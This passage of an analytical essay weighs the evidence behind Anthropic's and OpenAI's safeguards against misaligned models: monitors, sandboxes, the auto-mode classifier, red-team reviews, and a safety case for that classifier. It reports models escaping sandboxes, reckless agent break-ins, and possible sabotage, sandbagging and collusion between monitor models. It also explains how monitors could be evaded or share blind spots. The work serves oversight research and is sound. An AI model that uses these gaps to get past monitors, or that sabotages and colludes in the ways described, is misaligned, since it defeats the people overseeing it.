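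Weight security has its own threat model, which excludes sophisticated insiders: people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview occasionally gets fairly sensitive access. A misaligned model with that kind of access would resemble one of these excluded insiders.

### The evidence behind the April rating

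Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". That rating depends mainly on Anthropic's view that the model was unlikely to attempt any of the six harms, and on monitors that would probably detect an attempt.

Anthropic tested the monitors much harder than it tested the blocking tools. A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways past them. The monitor in use at the time of the report caught most strategies of medium effort, but almost no attacks that used the best strategy a person had devised. When models wrote the attacks, working from varying amounts of detail about that strategy, it caught 14 of 15. In Anthropic's tests with SHADE-Arena, where an agent pursues a harmful side task during ordinary work, the monitor flagged 97% of attempts by agents that reasoned at length.

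Anthropic knew that the monitors missed some activity and that an agent could disable them in simple ways. It argued that Mythos Preview did not know about these weaknesses and would probably not exploit them, so the gaps were closer to a fixed reduction in the detection rate. This amounts to assuming that the model's choice of actions is unrelated to what the monitors miss. Anthropic concedes that its protection depends heavily on secrecy and would be weaker against a model deliberately trained on the relevant details.

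The company also expected a model that attacked once to attack again, which would give the monitors another chance. It supports this with a calculation. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with probability p, independently. The chance of exactly one attack is

n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The chance of exactly one attack in n independent opportunities is highest when p, the chance of an attack at each opportunity, is 1/n. Even then it is only 44% for three opportunities, and it falls towards 37% as the number of opportunities grows. Anthropic concludes that the model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

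The conclusion is correct, but it doesn't imply that a model that attacks once will probably attack again. If a model has a large number of opportunities, n, and attacks at each with probability p = 1/n, it has a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking exactly once and a 26% chance of attacking more than once. So in 58% of the cases where it attacks at all, it attacks only once, and that share is higher when p is lower. The calculation also assumes that the model's decisions are independent, whereas a model with a lasting goal could wait for one especially good opportunity.

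Redwood Research questions the other main basis for the rating, Anthropic's view that its alignment assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. If the assessment is less reliable than Anthropic thinks, the rating depends more on the safeguards, and of these, the sandboxes and classifiers have the least relevant evidence to support them.

### The August and September statements

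Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still includes these tools. In a later summary, Anthropic lists "sandboxing or auto-mode classifiers" among the measures on its most autonomous internal agents, as it had in April. The summary does not repeat the warning that staff had not evaluated either tool against these risks. Anthropic was also still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection, which suggests that the listed measures were not yet guaranteed in every session.

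Anthropic's August risk report, which the blogger thezvi reviews claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, now splits the risk from each kind of misalignment into how likely it is, how much harm it would do and what fraction of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic judges that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It considers this only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects the model's behaviour broadly. Anthropic is therefore less confident in its safeguards where the cause of harm is least like an accident and closer to a model with a goal of its own.

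Much of this depends on the report's first claim, that current models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason and act without revealing what they are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that if this is false, many of its other claims fail. thezvi thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but he rejects the claim about unknown, broad misalignment because a company that has failed to detect a problem is unlikely to have prevented its effects. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model as reliably as it assumes, since it found the 2026 break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

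He also objects that the August report, like the April assessment, excludes honest mistakes. He cites Nate Soares' point that a merely careless agent could start other agents that turn out to be misaligned. Auto mode's rule against launching unsupervised agents may help here, since it applies equally to careless and scheming agents.

Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its claims still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The two accounts are compatible if the incidents added to its uncertainty.

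In September, after examining its four break-ins, Anthropic wrote that the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, but that if it did occur, auto mode and the filters against hacking "would add a layer of defense". This claim concerns models that recklessly pursue an assigned task, a narrower threat than the one in the April assessment. Anthropic had replayed records of such behaviour through auto mode, with good results for two models and poor results for a third. These results suggest a layer of defense, but not a dependable one, and they are much weaker evidence of protection against deliberate sabotage. Because Anthropic calls the behaviour "misaligned" in the same passage, a reader could easily take the sentence as a claim about any misaligned model.

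Anthropic was more guarded in its advice to customers. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, reports that the company urged early users not to run the model unmonitored where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse, and said that auto mode reduces this risk without eliminating it. The claim about auto mode concerns recklessness, and the tests of overeager behaviour are fairly relevant to it.

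### OpenAI's assessments

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's "defense in depth" into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. When staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and misalignment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on the plan, reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

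The containment stage has the best evidence because OpenAI tested it against attackers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training. This test is relevant to a misaligned model because the attacking models were looking for gaps, whatever their reasons. However, it covers the research environment, and OpenAI notes that customers use its released models in different settings.

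OpenAI also uses its action classifier, Auto-review, in-house. In a post on persistent agents, which run over long periods, OpenAI describes combining Auto-review and Codex's sandbox with trusted control services, a separate identity for each agent and records of the agents' actions. Auto-review's designers had warned in April against treating it as protection from scheming. Using it as one part of a larger system is consistent with that warning, as long as OpenAI does not count on it to stop a scheming model.

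OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used what it had learned to build new evaluations.

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's formal risk process covers released models and, in some cases, models used only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind would plan for such a model as they would for an untrusted insider. By that standard, evidence from accidents is not enough, and a safeguard has to be tested against an opponent trying to defeat it.

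### What outside reviewers examined

Outside reviewers have concentrated on monitoring. METR's exercise at Anthropic found several new weaknesses in the monitors, none as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about, and the company has since fixed some of them. This is somewhat reassuring about whether Anthropic understood its monitors' worst flaws, but it also means that an outsider with three weeks did not find the most serious ones.

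*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar exercise by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research. Over three weeks in July and August, they studied OpenAI's code, internal documents and monitor instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI completed changes already under way.

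METR had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic assessment, the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. The review (METR, 2026) relied on that report, the model's system card, outside research and non-public evidence from Anthropic. METR added its own estimate of how long a task the model could complete and early results from unreleased evaluations. This kind of review can check whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence, but it can't make up for a missing test of a particular safeguard.

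### The argument for layers

Because individual safeguards are weak, both companies use several, so that one may catch what another misses. One layer can also make another more effective. Anthropic claims that blocking tools make an attempt harder to hide, which is plausible because a model that has to try three routes leaves more evidence than one that succeeds on the first try. Even an imperfect monitor may then catch the model before it does something irreversible.

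Layering safeguards adds less protection when one kind of behaviour can defeat several of them. Suppose three safeguards each miss 20% of a misaligned model's harmful attempts. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.8% of attempts (0.2³). Now suppose one attempt in ten uses a method none of them can catch. Each safeguard would still miss 20% overall if it independently missed about 11% of the remaining attempts. But together they would miss about 10.1% of all attempts, nearly thirteen times as many as before. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 10.0%.

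A model could hide a flaw in ordinary code using only edits that both a sandbox and auto mode allow. The monitors might catch the model if its written reasoning revealed the plan, but a model with strong covert capabilities could leave the plan out. Code review would then be the remaining safeguard. At Anthropic, code is reviewed by humans and by a Claude model that looks for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities and changes that don't match their stated purpose. A model that does safety research badly on purpose is even harder to stop, because it never needs to take an action that a sandbox or classifier would block.

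The layers may also share blind spots because Claude models do much of the checking. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 powered both the monitors and the automated code review, and auto mode's classifier is also a Claude model. Anthropic considered it unlikely that its models would deliberately cover for one another. It ran a few small tests in which a Claude model acting as a monitor had a reason to overlook another copy's misbehaviour, and saw nothing concerning, though it concedes that the scenarios were probably unrealistic. Even without colluding, the models could overlook the same things because they have similar training.

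Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. This is a good use of a skilled model, but the results are reliable only if the model reports what it finds. Anthropic acknowledges this condition by explicitly excluding the case in which the model consistently holds back.

Sometimes a safeguard is not running at all. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the model that escaped could do, and so was not monitoring it. The company now requires a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing power. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for stopping a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months.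 Those filters address misuse by people, but a safeguard against misalignment can also fail to run. A company that multiplies the miss rates of its safeguards should first confirm that each one is running.

### A safety case for one classifier

A safety case can expose these problems because it makes a company write down its assumptions. Engineers already use safety cases for nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them for AI partly because an explicit argument that a system is safe enough is easier to test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

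The claim "this classifier lowers the risk from a misaligned model" is a useful one to try, with auto mode as the classifier. The claim first needs a comparison. Auto mode might lower the risk compared with an agent that has no checks and still raise it compared with an agent in a well-built sandbox. A more exact version would be:

*A misaligned model working in Claude Code causes serious harm less often with auto mode than it would with the same access and no checks.*

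The claim depends on at least five assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence available | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful step reaches the classifier | Most shell commands and web requests do; edits inside the project folder do not | How much of the harm a misaligned model could do without any step that the classifier checks |
| The classifier recognises the step as harmful even if the model chose it to look harmless | Tests on disguised data thefts and on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks; rules against disabling logs and changing permissions | Tests in which a capable model tries to get harmful actions past the classifier |
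| A blocked model does not soon succeed another way | Limited replays in which Mythos 5 tried simple variations on a blocked action | Long live sessions with a model that learns from each refusal |
| The classifier does not favour the model or share its blind spots | Anthropic's small tests of Claude models as monitors | The same kind of test on auto mode's own classifier, with a model trained to be misaligned |
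| Users do not give the agent more access or watch it less because auto mode is on | Surveys in which developers report relaxing in isolated environments | A measurement of how auto mode changes what users allow and notice |

The available evidence supports a weak version of the claim. Auto mode would block some actions a misaligned model might take, such as openly disabling a log. If nothing else changed, blocking even one harmful action would lower the risk. The evidence does not show by how much, and the reduction could be close to zero for a model that avoids obvious violations. But risk could also rise if users respond to auto mode by giving agents access they would otherwise have withheld.

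Anthropic could obtain most of the missing evidence. It already uses SHADE-Arena and human attackers to test its monitors, and it could run the same attacks against auto mode, letting the attacking model see each refusal and try again. It has also trained deliberately misaligned models for other experiments, and could test the classifier on one of them in a simulated environment. Good results would justify a stronger claim about models of similar ability, but they would not show that the classifier would stop a more capable model, or one that behaved well because it recognised the test.

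Until then, the evidence would support a scope statement like this:

> Auto mode reduces harm from overeager actions, honest mistakes and prompt injection, and may block some openly harmful actions by a model pursuing its own goal. No published test shows how often it stops a model that is trying to get past it, so there isn't enough evidence to rely on it to contain such a model or to use it in place of a sandbox.
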